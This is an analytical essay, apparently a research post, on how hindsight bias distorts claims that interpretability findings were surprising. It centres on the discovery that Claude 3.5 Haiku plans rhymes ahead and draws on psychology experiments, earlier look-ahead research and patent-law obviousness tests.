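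*Hindsight Devalues Science*, a LessWrong post, listed supposed findings from sociology and only later revealed that each was the opposite of what the researchers had found. One reader admitted to instantly believing most of them. If someone would have called a finding obvious whichever way it came out, their calling it obvious doesn't show whether they could have predicted it.

Self-esteem may widen the gap between authors and readers. According to Roese and Vohs, people who feel responsible for a bad outcome tend to say they could never have seen it coming, which protects them from blame. Bystanders, such as the supporters of a losing team, tend to say they knew it would happen. Unlike its authors, a paper's readers are bystanders. But the parallel is loose, because a discovery is a success and authors have no blame to avoid.

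### Does a big enough surprise protect the memory?

In Fischhoff's first experiment, the less likely an outcome had seemed, the more its estimated odds rose when students believed it had happened. This suggests that hindsight bias is stronger for more surprising results, which matter most to the case for open-ended search.

Other studies found that surprise can weaken or reverse the bias. Mazursky and Ofir (1990) reported cases in which people insisted after a surprising outcome that they could never have expected it. Blank and colleagues describe the effects of surprise found since then as varied and "quite complex".

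The Nixon study contains a hint of a reversal. In one class, about 60% of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they thought had not happened. Fischhoff and Beyth note that the trips produced fewer concrete results than many observers had expected. The students may have noticed this at the time and remembered their surprise. Fischhoff and Beyth proposed this explanation after seeing the data, and they offer others.

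Roese and Vohs reconcile much of this by looking at how people respond to surprise. A surprising outcome makes people search for an explanation. If they find one that fits, the outcome comes to seem inevitable and the bias can be larger than usual; otherwise, the outcome stays surprising.

The couplet result surprised the team but is easy to explain by comparison with human poets. On this account, both the team and its readers should find it hard to recover the original expectation. People's memories of surprise are probably more reliable for results that still puzzle them. This is an inference from studies of fields such as politics and business.

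### What reduces the bias

Fischhoff's 2025 review finds that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. In an early study of his, recounted in *I knew it all along*, participants showed the bias even after learning about it and being told to avoid it. *Prejudices about Bias* (Fischhoff, 1985) describes a review of attempts to fix supposed flaws in the experiments, for instance by giving people more reason to care about the answers. None of these changes consistently reduced the bias, so carelessness does not explain it. A paper's report that its authors were surprised is therefore hardly more reliable if it adds that they are aware of hindsight bias.

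Imagining the opposite result works better. Slovic and Fischhoff asked people who knew a study's result to explain how it could have come out the other way, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. Roese and Vohs describe a similar experiment in which physicians read a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less bias than those who did not.

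Asking people for too many alternatives can backfire. In a study that Munnich and colleagues summarise, Sanna and colleagues asked some people for two thoughts about how the Gurkha war might have ended differently, and others for ten. Two thoughts made a different ending seem more likely, but ten made it seem less likely, apparently because people took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that it was far-fetched. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three.

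A reader inclined to call the couplet finding obvious can test that by imagining that Lindsey and colleagues had found improvisation instead. That result would have been easy to explain, because the model produces one token at a time, its training rewards it for predicting the next one, and many words rhyme with "grab it" loosely enough for it to choose at the last moment. Since improvisation would have seemed just as natural, the real result was not obvious. However, the exercise cannot show what probability the reader would have given to planning beforehand, and it depends on the reader doing it honestly.

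Asking early also helps, because the bias grows with time. Roese and Vohs suggest that the best time to look back may be within a few hours of the event, when emotions have settled but memory is still detailed. For a research team, that would mean writing down, on the day a result comes in, what each member had expected. Such a note is weaker evidence than a forecast but considerably stronger than an interview a year later.

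### From students to researchers

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and online workers judging matters in which they had no stake. Fischhoff chose events that his students would not know well. Interpretability researchers have thought about their subject for years and may have argued for a particular prediction in front of colleagues, which should make that prediction easier to remember.

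It is unclear whether expertise protects people from hindsight bias. A 1991 analysis that pooled earlier studies found less bias among experts, but a 2004 analysis with more studies and a stricter definition of expertise found no relation. Roese and Vohs think the effect of expertise depends on feedback. In one experiment, baseball players swung a real bat at a simulated ball, predicted where the ball would go, saw where it went, and tried to recall their prediction. Experts showed less bias than novices. Batters and weather forecasters quickly learn the result of every swing or forecast, whereas political experts and clinical psychologists get feedback that is rare and hard to interpret.

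Interpretability is closer to the second pair, because projects take months and a researcher who never writes down a probability cannot find out how good their expectations were. Roese and Vohs also suggest that expertise could have opposite effects on different components of hindsight bias. Experts may remember their own forecasts better, but they also find explanations more easily and may mistake that ease for foresight. If so, a senior researcher would be fairly good at recalling their own predictions but poor at judging whether a colleague's finding was obvious.

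None of the experiments described here tested scientists on discoveries in their own field. The physicians come closest, since they were reasoning about problems from their own profession, and they showed the bias. Interpretability researchers probably show it too, but the size of the effect in students is a poor guide to its size in researchers.

### The pull of publication

If hindsight bias were the only influence, authors would tend to understate how surprised they had been, because their memories would have drifted towards having expected the result. Readers could then safely believe an author who said a year later that a result had astonished them.

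But researchers also gain from being surprised. Slovic and Fischhoff observed in 1977 that psychologists were under growing pressure to show that their work was informative, and that the usual test was whether the results surprised people. In 1985 Fischhoff repeated a cynical view of the profession, that one good "quirk" of human behaviour, documented in half a dozen articles, is enough for tenure in most departments. The referee who counted a lack of surprise against the emergent misalignment paper applied the same test in AI research. None of this measures how far researchers exaggerate their surprise, and some have the opposite motive. Fischhoff noted in his first paper that people find it flattering to believe they knew all along, and a researcher with a theory to defend may prefer to have predicted the result.

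Hindsight bias and the wish for a striking result distort judgments of surprise in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily cancel. Hindsight bias affects everyone who knows the result, while only the authors and their employers gain much from calling it a surprise. Critics who judge a finding obvious therefore have no comparable incentive to offset their hindsight bias. Hindsight bias also grows with time and when people have a good explanation for the result, whereas the reward for surprise is presumably greatest when a paper is new and its authors are trying to get it noticed. The same researcher could therefore overstate their surprise at publication and understate it five years later.

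Errors in judging surprise can differ in size and direction even within a single case. Suppose a team would have given planning a probability of 0.15 in advance, a surprisal of 2.74 bits. If hindsight doubles the odds, the team will remember a probability of about 0.26, or 1.94 bits. If the team then writes only that it had expected improvisation, a reader may assume it had given planning a probability of 0.05, or 4.32 bits. That reader would overestimate the surprisal by about 1.6 bits, twice the 0.8 bits by which the team's memory underestimates it.

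Errors that cancel on average can still mislead. Suppose ten findings each carried 2 bits of surprise. Five teams overstate their surprise by 1 bit and five understate it by 1 bit, so the average is correct. Someone who then picks the five findings with the highest reported surprise, to show what open-ended search can do, will choose the five overstated ones and report an average of 3 bits.

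## What researchers say they had expected

The main evidence of what Anthropic's team expected from the couplet is what its members said after they knew the result. They described their expectations in at least six places, including the research paper and podcasts, and their accounts differ.

### Six accounts of one expectation

The first two accounts appeared on 27 March 2025. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the team "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". Further down the page, it called this expectation a guess and added that if Claude improvised, an attribution graph for the last word would show two parallel paths, one ensuring that the word made sense and the other that it rhymed.

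In the paper, Lindsey and colleagues describe the same circuit, in which rhyme features and meaning features together promote "rabbit". They write that they "initially hypothesized" this, a weaker claim than saying they set out to show it, and they don't say who held the hypothesis, when, or how firmly. They also acknowledge that earlier work had found evidence of planning in language models.

The same day, Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, posted the announcement on LessWrong. A reader there was shocked that the team hadn't thought the model planned ahead. To this reader, models since at least GPT-2, released in 2019, had written verse that seemed impossible without anticipating a rhyme at least a handful of tokens ahead. Someone replied for the team that its members had not really doubted that models plan in general. They had considered various hypotheses, including "unknown unknowns",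 and this kind of planning in poetry was not obviously the best hypothesis until they saw the evidence.

In a Hacker News discussion of the announcement, Chris Olah, another of the authors and the leader of interpretability research at Anthropic, wrote that many researchers, including Olah, had long believed that predicting the next word really well requires doing a lot more than that. For example, when someone asks Claude what to call a person who studies the stars, it answers "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", it needs information about the noun that will follow. Olah called this planning on a very small scale and argued that next-word training alone is enough to encourage it.

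Emmanuel Ameisen, lead author of the companion methods paper, gave a different impression in Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, a podcast interview recorded after the papers came out. Ameisen had thought it quite possible that models work only by being very good at predicting the next token, with no internal representation of where the text is heading. Learning otherwise was "a pretty big update", "at least for me". Ameisen was also surprised, though less so, by how many features the model has for the sounds of words.

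Josh Batson, the paper's corresponding author, gave the fullest account in *Inside the Mind of an AI Model*, the 12 June 2025 episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem?* Batson had been "completely wrong" about the couplet. Batson explained that models often seem to do two or three things at once and combine the results, rather like a majority vote. The team had seen this in arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Claude estimates the rough size of the answer along one path and works out its last digit along another, and only 95 fits both. A poem has to make sense and rhyme, so Batson had a hunch that Claude would write one the same way, but a colleague looked into it and found planning instead. Batson also blamed having underestimated Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was not Anthropic's smartest model, and having been stuck, perhaps like many people, in the habit of thinking that models work one word at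 a time.

### Do the accounts conflict?

Most of these statements can be true together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before tracing the circuit the team gave a probability of 0.4 to improvisation, 0.3 to planning (choosing the rhyme before writing the line), and 0.3 to something it had not thought of. Improvisation was then its best guess, planning was not obviously the best hypothesis, and unknown unknowns had a substantial share of the probability. The surprisal of planning was only 1.74 bits, so the team's best guess was wrong even though it had not thought the right answer improbable.

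The strongest and mildest versions are harder to reconcile, because people seldom set out to show something they regard as one of several open possibilities. The purpose of each may also have influenced its wording. Anthropic wrote the announcement for general readers, and a complete reversal makes a better story than a modest revision. The LessWrong reply was to someone who had just called the team's expectation shocking, so its writer had a reason to make the expectation sound less naive. The paper's wording falls between the two and is probably the best guide to what the group as a whole thought.

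It is also unclear who the "we" in the announcement were. Batson describes the hunch as a personal one and credits a colleague with the discovery. "We" could refer to a view that the whole team held, or to one senior researcher's hunch that nobody had challenged.

Olah's belief is compatible with Batson's because it is much more general. Choosing "An" requires information about one word ahead, while "rabbit" is the seventh word of its line and its features were active before the first. Someone could be sure that good prediction involves some looking ahead and still expect a small model to choose its rhyme only at the end of the line. Batson also said he had underestimated Haiku, and a person might have expected planning from a larger model but not from this one.

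Differences in description explain only part of the disagreement. Ameisen's big update was about whether models look beyond the next token at all. Olah had long had a firm view on roughly that question, and according to the LessWrong reply, the team had not really been in doubt about it. So Ameisen and Olah appear to have had different expectations about the same thing, and the reply described the team as more united than it was.

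### From "we were surprised" to "nobody expected it"

People who cite the couplet as an unforeseen discovery usually rely on the researchers' statement that they were surprised. This assumes that the researchers are sincere and remember correctly, that their expectations were typical of informed people, and that they were surprised by the same finding that is under discussion.

A Hacker News reader of Anthropic's announcement pointed out that a company studying its own product will be tempted to oversell it. Admitting a mistake usually makes a speaker more believable, but the mistake here was underestimating Claude, so the admission also advertises the model.

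The best reason to believe the team's reports of surprise is that it did not claim to be surprised by everything. The two papers covered ten kinds of behaviour, and the announcement gives three examples of surprising results. The finding that Claude uses many of the same features in English, French and Chinese is not one of them, although it is at least as flattering. Perrigo reported in the *Time* article *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* that researchers had conjectured something similar for years and that earlier work supported it. A team inventing surprises would have had little reason to be so selective. Batson also gives a technical reason for the mistake and credits someone else with correcting it. The team probably did expect improvisation, though phrases such as "completely wrong" are a poor measure of how strongly.

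Hindsight bias would tend to make researchers forget that a finding surprised them, but memory can also exaggerate what they had expected. Researchers who leaned slightly towards improvisation, while considering several other ideas, could come to remember it as a firm prediction after telling others a few times how it turned out to be wrong.

The accounts do agree on a detail that would be odd to misremember. The announcement, the paper and Batson's interview all include the idea that one set of influences would handle sense and another rhyme, with the two meeting at the last word. Someone with only a vague expectation would be less likely to have a particular circuit in mind. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between strangers, because the three accounts come from colleagues who had worked on the same publications.

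**Typicality** is the weakest assumption, because the team's own statements count against it. If many researchers had long believed what Olah believed, some informed people at least partly expected the result. The team may even have been worse placed than outsiders to guess it. Batson's expectation of parallel paths drew on the addition result, which the team published on the same day as the couplet result. Researchers elsewhere didn't know about the parallel paths in addition, so they had one less reason to expect them in a poem.

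A defender can answer that the shocked reader on LessWrong was also judging in hindsight. Other readers who had seen the results reacted differently. One on Hacker News still maintained that such a model cannot plan ahead, because it has nowhere to put a plan and no memory once it has produced a token. One LessWrong commenter listed two findings from the papers as surprising, but not the planning. Another wondered whether planning was a change from earlier models.

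These reactions suggest that opinion was already divided, since people who disagree this much after seeing the evidence are unlikely to have agreed beforehand. Perrigo wrote that the discovery contradicted the conventional wisdom "in at least some quarters", which seems about right. Others had also expected improvisation, but the researchers' surprise does not show that the field as a whole did.

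The accounts describe different surprises. In the announcement, the surprise is that the model planned at all. The LessWrong reply narrows this to planning of a particular kind, and adds that interpretability researchers are often surprised by the specific mechanism a model uses. Ameisen was surprised partly by the broad discovery that models look past the next token, and partly by the number of features for sounds. A quotation about one of these surprises does not show that another was unanticipated.

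The defender's best reply is that all the accounts concern the same observation, which is that features for possible rhymes were active before the line began, and that even the shocked reader had not claimed to expect it, since a handful of tokens is less than a line. *Anticipation in LLMs*, a forum post, infers anticipation from a model's use of "with" to lead up to a rhyme on "you", but acknowledges other explanations. This kind of evidence suggests that a model settles on a rhyme in advance, but doesn't show how far in advance.

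Even the word "plan" is ambiguous. In the Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's announcement, one reader worried that it would suggest higher-order logical reasoning. Another took it to mean some form of search, ideally with backtracking, which the architecture rules out while the model is producing text. By that definition, the team found no planning, and its original expectation was correct. Stating the finding as "features for candidate rhymes were active at the line break" avoids the ambiguity.

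Together, the four assumptions support a smaller claim than people usually make. Before anyone traced the circuit, at least one senior member of the team, and probably most of those working on the poem, expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose its rhyme at the end of the line.

### Which testimony deserves most trust

Researchers can show what they expected in several ways. The best evidence either dates from before the result or records effort they would not have spent on a result they expected. The table lists the strongest kind first.

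| Evidence of a prior expectation | What the team has offered for the couplet |
|---|---|
| A dated note from before the result | None cited |
| An experiment designed to show the opposite | A sentence in the announcement, written afterwards |
| Time spent hunting a supposed bug | None mentioned |
| A statement in the research paper | Improvisation as the initial hypothesis |
| An interview | Batson's and Ameisen's recollections |

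A dated note does not depend on memory, and it preserves the original wording. A message to a colleague that predicted two paths meeting at the last word would show what the writer expected, when, and at what level of description. A private message is in some ways better than a published statement, because the writer had no audience to impress. But a team can still publish only the notes that make a result look surprising.

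An experiment designed to show the opposite ranks next because researchers choose designs before they have results. They choose prompts and comparisons and plan figures based on what they hope to show. The couplet fits the team's story fairly well. "Carrot" suggests "rabbit" by meaning and "grab it" suggests it by sound, so the line is a natural choice for showing two paths converging on one word. But it would suit a test for planning almost as well. Researchers may also design an experiment around a hypothesis without being confident in it. The announcement is only a later report that such a design existed, and the original analysis plan, if there was one, would be much better evidence.

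Searching for a bug is a different kind of evidence that researchers did not expect a result. The LessWrong reply describes such a search during earlier work by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023). *Towards Monosemanticity* reports that work, in which the team trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer language model. They found hundreds of features for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics, another for "the" in mathematics, and one active on "the" mainly in writing about materials science. According to the reply, the team was quite surprised, took these features as a sign that something was wrong with its setup, and investigated for some time before it understood why the model had them, although the explanation "now feels obvious".

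A reader of the 2023 paper offered one explanation for the features. In a one-layer model, features are close to the output, so they act almost directly on the prediction of the next word. A feature that seems absurdly narrow as a detector of "the" is useful for predicting the next word, because "the" is likely to precede different nouns in an article about alloys than in a proof.

People do not usually look for a bug in a result they expected, so the search for one suggests that the researchers were surprised. Bricken and colleagues also recorded the surprise in 2023, when they wrote that such features were "not what we expected to find". The account of the search itself comes from memory, in the 2025 reply. The researchers remember being surprised by something they now find obvious, but a critic meeting the explanation for the first time would know only that it seems obvious.

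How much a bug hunt reveals depends on how far the researchers trusted their tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of a bug, that a bug would produce features like these 30% of the time, and that a sound setup would produce them 5% of the time. Once the features appear, the probability of a bug is

(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.4

and checking the code is clearly worthwhile. If the researcher had given a sound setup a 50% chance of producing such features, the same calculation would give only 0.06. But if the tool is so new that the initial chance of a bug is 40%, the answer is 0.29 even with that 50% expectation. Someone using an untested method may therefore hunt for bugs after seeing a perfectly predictable result. Records of how often the same team checked its unsurprising results would help to separate the two cases.

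A paper's statement of what its authors expected ranks lower because they wrote it after the result, usually as part of a story about why the result matters. It has some advantages over an interview. The authors have agreed on the wording, and any co-author who remembers differently can object before publication. The statement can also include the reasons for the expectation, as an older case from vision research shows.

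In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) described a previously undocumented family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. These neurons respond where fine detail on one side gives way to smoother texture on the other. The paper opens with a different family, curve detectors, which the researchers were not particularly surprised to find. They explain that biologists had already discovered curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals, and that it is easy to imagine how a network could build them from edge detectors and to guess how the rest of the network would use them.

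A critic can check those reasons, but not a bare statement that a finding was surprising. For example, the critic can search the biology literature from before 2021 for neurons that respond to the same change of texture, or ask whether anyone had proposed a use for them. However, the researchers wrote down their reasons when they already knew which neurons the network contained, and by then it is easy to come up with reasons for having expected something.

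Reports like these also come from a small group of researchers. Olah co-wrote the papers on vision neurons, on "the" and on the couplet, and Batson co-wrote the last two. If the same people are surprised three times, their surprise may reflect how they form expectations as much as how unpredictable networks are.

Interviews come last because they are the furthest from the event and because the interviewer helps to shape the answers. Batson first told the host of *What's Your Problem?* about a hunch that separate processes for sense and rhyme would combine. The host compared this with the familiar claim that language models are "just next word generators", and Batson took up the phrase. This made a fairly sophisticated guess about parallel circuits sound like the popular idea that a chatbot is autocomplete. These are different expectations, and only the first came with a reason drawn from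 the team's own research.

But of the six accounts, only the interview links the expectation of parallel paths to a named person and explains where it came from. Anyone checking the team's story could learn from it whose notes to ask for, and that the notes should mention addition.

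## Earlier papers and forum posts as evidence of anticipation

A paper or forum post that predates a finding is free of hindsight about it. If the text describes the finding, at least one person had already thought of it, whatever the discoverers remember expecting. Hindsight can still affect which old texts people look for and how generously they read them.

### Searching and grading

A search works best if it starts by splitting the finding into parts, because an earlier text may contain some and not others. The couplet finding has five:

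- The model's activations carry information about words well beyond the next one.
- In verse, this includes information about the coming rhyme.
- The information is present at the line break.
- More than one candidate is active there, such as "rabbit" and "habit".
- The candidates influence the words that lead up to the rhyme.

The search also needs a cut-off date. The safest is October 2024, when Claude 3.5 Haiku came out, because the team may have talked about its graphs before publishing in March 2025. Researchers revise papers and forum users edit old comments, so the earliest surviving copy is the one that counts.

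A search for earlier versions of a finding naturally starts with the paper's account of related work, then moves to the works it cites and the forums where researchers discuss half-formed ideas. The results fall into four grades.

| Earlier statement | What it shows about informed expectations |
|---|---|
| A passing guess | Someone had considered the possibility, but perhaps without thinking it likely |
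| An argued conjecture | Reasons to expect the finding were available, and others who knew them might have agreed |
| A result in a smaller or different model | Informed people should have taken the possibility seriously, though it might not have carried over |
| A full description of the mechanism | For anyone who had read it, the finding was a confirmation |

Whether the writer believed the statement is worth recording separately. Someone who describes a mechanism and then rejects it shows that people had considered it, but also that an informed person thought it unlikely.

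### Published research on looking ahead

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the coming text they could recover from a model's activations at a single token. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. In one experiment, they took the activations at the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" and transplanted them into an unrelated prompt to see whether the model would write "New York City". Their best method, which used a prompt trained to extract the information, predicted later tokens with just over 48% accuracy at most. A baseline based only on which tokens commonly follow each other reached 20.1%.

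The experiments reached three tokens beyond the next one, but "rabbit" is the seventh word of its line. They also used only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which probably made the later tokens easier to recover.

A model's activations might predict later words even if the model never prepares for them. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished two explanations for this. In "pre-caching", the model computes something that is useless for the next token because it will help later. In "breadcrumbs", the features that best predict the next token happen to help with later ones too.

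They separated the two by changing how models learn. Let θᵢ be the model's parameters as it uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ its prediction error at position j. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters according to the sum

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j greater than i reward the model for doing something now that reduces its error later. Wu and colleagues removed those terms, a method they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the model performed. They first tried an artificial task that a small model could do well only by preparing in advance. In one version, the error was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. On ordinary text, GPT-2 seemed to do little pre-caching, but the amount grew with model size and was no longer negligible in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

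An informed reader in 2024 could have concluded from the GPT-2 result that Claude 3.5 Haiku would improvise, or from the trend that a larger commercial model would prepare. Batson later explained that the team had underestimated Haiku, which is consistent with giving too little weight to the trend.

Researchers still dispute whether looking ahead amounts to planning. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, by using a linear map to predict tokens up to five positions ahead. The more a feature looked like a product of pre-caching, the less it contributed to these predictions, and the paper concludes that the look-ahead does not come from implicit planning. Information can also be readable from a model without the model using it. *Where's the Plan?* tested whether models use the rhyme information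 that its probes found at the line break, and only Gemma-3-27B did. A critic who cites *Future Lens* as an early discovery of planning therefore overstates what it found.

The clearest earlier evidence of something like planning came from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. They found that activations on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the choice of the current move, and that attention components carried information from later moves back to earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

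This result comes from a different kind of model, but it includes what the language research lacked, a future choice that shapes the present one. It was still only modest evidence about language models, because good chess depends on looking ahead much more obviously than predicting text does. It also concerned one line of play, with no rival candidates. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network considers several possible sequences and processes positions up to seven moves ahead. That is a closer parallel to the candidates "rabbit" and "habit", but the paper appeared in May 2025, two months after the couplet finding.

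Lindsey and colleagues cite the chess result as earlier work, along with networks that learned to plan in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They also cite evidence that a language model's activations at the line breaks between paragraphs contain information about the topics of later paragraphs. This evidence anticipates the location of their finding, but it concerns topics in prose.

### What people wrote about rhyme

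None of these studies from before the couplet finding dealt with verse, but people on forums had been arguing about how models rhyme since soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. One commenter thought ChatGPT rhymed so reliably that it was almost certainly planning somewhere to make the two line endings match. The commenter reasoned that if it ended one line on any plausible word and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the next, it would often find none that fitted the grammar and the meaning.

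Another participant suggested that the original model already looked ahead and that later training only put more weight on what it found. The discussion also included a proposal to use interpretability research to determine which of two similar models planned its rhymes more.

The author argued for this conjecture and was confident in it, but did not settle where the planning happens or how it affects the rest of the line. It still refutes the claim that nobody would have thought to test for planned rhymes, because someone had suggested that test about two years before the finding.

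*Anticipation in LLMs*, online by April 2024, discusses the mechanism in more detail and reaches the opposite conclusion. Its author initially thought it plausible that a model might think in pairs of rhymes, and that its choice of pair might influence other words before the rhymes appeared, but then judged that neither GPT-3 nor GPT-4 does this. In these models' poems, the second rhyme of a pair tends to suit the subject less well than the first, and a model that had chosen the two words together should have found a better match. For example, in a poem about an angry turtle, "shell" is a natural ending, but "tell" seems to be there mainly to rhyme with it.

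That argument counts against the model choosing both rhymes in advance, but not against the planning that Lindsey and colleagues found. By the time Claude 3.5 Haiku reached the line break, the prompt had already fixed the first rhyme, "grab it". A model that starts planning at that point will still tend to produce a weaker second rhyme.

*Anticipation in LLMs* also thanks Adam Jermyn, who later co-authored the couplet paper, for comments. So at least one member of the team had probably come across the idea of planned rhymes about a year before the finding, in a text that advised against believing it.

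Other forum discussions were about looking ahead more generally. In late 2022, one participant made the argument about "a" and "an" that Olah later repeated. Others replied that a model that infers the noun only to choose the right article is still working on the next word. Wu and colleagues later tested much the same distinction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* has since confirmed this one-word planning in some Qwen-3 models, where features for a word such as "accountant" cause the model to write "an".

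*The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word*, a post from 2023, argues that ChatGPT follows a loose plan when it tells a story, since its stories go through the same stages each time. The post was a response to Stephen Wolfram, who had said in a video that the model writes without a global plan. In the comments, one reader objected that the model could not store a plan anywhere except in the text. Another was fairly certain that its activations contained structures for groups of possible continuations. Opinion was divided in 2023, as it was among readers of the finding in 2025.

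The table sets the main earlier statements against the five parts of the finding.

| Source | Later words | Rhyme | Line break | Several candidates | Effect on words between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Found | No | No | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues | General preparation only | No | No | No | No |
| Jenner and colleagues | Future chess moves | No | No | No | Effect on current move |
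| Research on paragraphs | Topics only | No | Found | No | No |
| Comment on ChatGPT | Argued | Argued | No | No | No |
| *Anticipation in LLMs* | Considered, doubted | Considered, doubted | No | No | Considered, doubted |

No row is complete, and the column for several candidates is empty. None of these texts mentions the comparison phrases that led up to "rabbit" either. The other four parts had all appeared somewhere by mid-2024, but a reader would have had to put them together.

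### Circles for days and months

In a second case, anticipating the finding required combining much less earlier work. In 2024, Engels and co-authors reported that language models represent the days of the week as points on one circle and the months of the year as points on another. As Lindsey and colleagues recount, Liu and colleagues had already discovered that one-layer transformers learn circular representations of numbers when trained on modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around after reaching a fixed number.

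With n numbers in the cycle, a network can place the number k at the point

(cos 2πk/n, sin 2πk/n)

and add m by turning that point through an angle of 2πm/n. Nanda and colleagues proposed an algorithm of this kind, which became known as the Clock. The days of the week are the case n = 7. Four days after Friday is Tuesday, just as 5 + 4 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

This result, from a smaller and different model, includes both the circle and a reason for it. It did not show that a model trained on ordinary text, which rarely requires calculations with weekdays, would learn the same representation. Later studies of ordinary arithmetic suggest that it might well not have carried over. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", while Kantamneni and Tegmark found a version of the Clock that works on a helix.

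The circles for weekdays were probably easier to foresee than the planned rhymes, since predicting them required only one published result and one step of reasoning. That step was especially short for the team behind the 2024 paper, because Max Tegmark, one of its members, had also co-written the early work on modular addition. The algorithm was harder to predict than the shape, because Zhong and colleagues had shown that some networks use their circles in a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

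### How patent law handles the same problem

Patent offices and courts routinely decide, after seeing an invention, whether people already knew of it and whether they could easily have arrived at it. They treat these as separate questions. A single earlier source anticipates an invention if it discloses every element in enough detail for a skilled person to make it. If no single source does, the invention may still be obvious, meaning a person of ordinary skill in the field would have arrived at it from what was already known.

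By this standard, nothing in the table anticipated the couplet finding, because every row has gaps. Whether the finding was obvious depends on whether a skilled person had a reason to combine the rows.

American courts used to decide whether earlier sources together made an invention obvious by looking for a "teaching, suggestion, or motivation" to combine them. *KSR v teleflex* (2007), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes this test as designed largely to combat hindsight bias. The Supreme Court rejected a rigid use of the test in the case the comment is named after. Holte and Sichelman (2019), in *Cycles of Obviousness*, compared court decisions from before and after the ruling and found a substantial increase in findings of obviousness, presumably because the rule had changed and not the inventions. Two people who judge an interpretability finding by different unstated rules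 for combining sources can likewise disagree without disputing any of the evidence.

Courts also accept evidence from the time of the invention that does not depend on a judge's sense of what was obvious. The inventor's case is stronger if others had tried and failed, if the field had long wanted a solution, or if experts had doubted that the approach would work. The case is weaker if several people independently arrived at the same thing at about the same time. *Combating Hindsight Reconstruction in Patent Prosecution* lists further arguments, including how many sources one has to combine and how far they "teach away" from the invention by discouraging it.

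Some of this evidence supports the couplet team. *Anticipation in LLMs* looked for signs of planned rhymes in model output, found no convincing ones, and steered readers away from the idea. A full reconstruction of the finding also needs at least three or four sources, one of them about chess. On the other side, the forum discussion of ChatGPT included a direct suggestion that interpretability researchers look for planned rhymes. On balance, testing for planned rhymes was an obvious step, but the result was not obvious in advance. For the use of comparison phrases, even the idea of testing for it was not obvious.

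### Mandel's experiments

*Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) reported the first experiments on hindsight bias in patent decisions. The bias was larger than Mandel had anticipated and larger than in other legal judgments. Jury instructions that described the bias and warned against it did not help.

According to 271 Patent Blog (2006), the study found that jurors were equally biased whether they decided as a group or alone, and that judges were as biased as jurors. Patent examiners, who assess inventions for a living, were less biased than jurors by 0.2 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random examiner would be less biased than a random juror about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups were the same. This evidence is among the most relevant to interpretability because an examiner's job is so similar to that of a researcher who reviews a colleague's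 finding. It suggests that experience alone does little to prevent the bias.

In *Patently Non-Obvious II*, Mandel later tested how people judge obviousness under the legal rules then in force. Mandel preferred to split the decision, so that people judge obviousness before they learn what the invention is. 271 Patent Blog reports that this made decisions far more accurate. Splitting the decision would also make the "suggestion" test unnecessary, since there would be no hindsight left to correct.

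Smart & Biggar's *Avoiding the hindsight trap in the context of a patent obviousness analysis* describes a similar procedure for expert witnesses, which the English judge Lord Justice Arnold proposed and called "sequential unmasking". The expert first states what was common knowledge in the field, then reads the earlier documents and says which steps those documents would have made obvious, and only then sees the patent. The same order would suit a review of an interpretability finding, provided the reviewer has not already heard the result. Most people in the field have now heard the couplet result, so they could not review it this way.

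### Where the analogy fails

The test in patent law is whether a skilled person could have made something, while a claim of surprise is about what people believed. The difference matters most when a text describes an idea and rejects it. In patent law, a source that fully discloses an invention anticipates it even if the author advises against using it. In research, a rejected hypothesis shows that someone had considered the finding, but it also supports the claim that informed people thought it unlikely.

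The person of ordinary skill is also a legal fiction, assumed to know every relevant earlier source. Few researchers in 2024 are likely to have read all three of the chess paper, the work on paragraph breaks and an old forum thread about ChatGPT's poetry. A finding could therefore be obvious in the legal sense and still surprise nearly everyone who worked on the subject.

Finally, a court must rule on each claim, because someone either gets a patent or does not. A reader of interpretability papers does not have to. The reader can conclude that people had largely foreseen one part of a finding but not another, and can express the difference as a probability.

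### Limits of the method and how to reduce them

People never publish most of their beliefs. Suppose ten researchers had expected a language model to plan its rhymes, and each had a 5% chance of saying so publicly. The probability that a perfect search would find nothing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An empty search is therefore weak evidence that nobody expected a result. Investigators can strengthen the evidence by asking people outside the team for dated private records, such as emails, lab messages and rejected grant proposals. They can also test the search on opinions that old surveys show were common. If it misses most of those, its failure to find an unusual opinion is little evidence that nobody held it.

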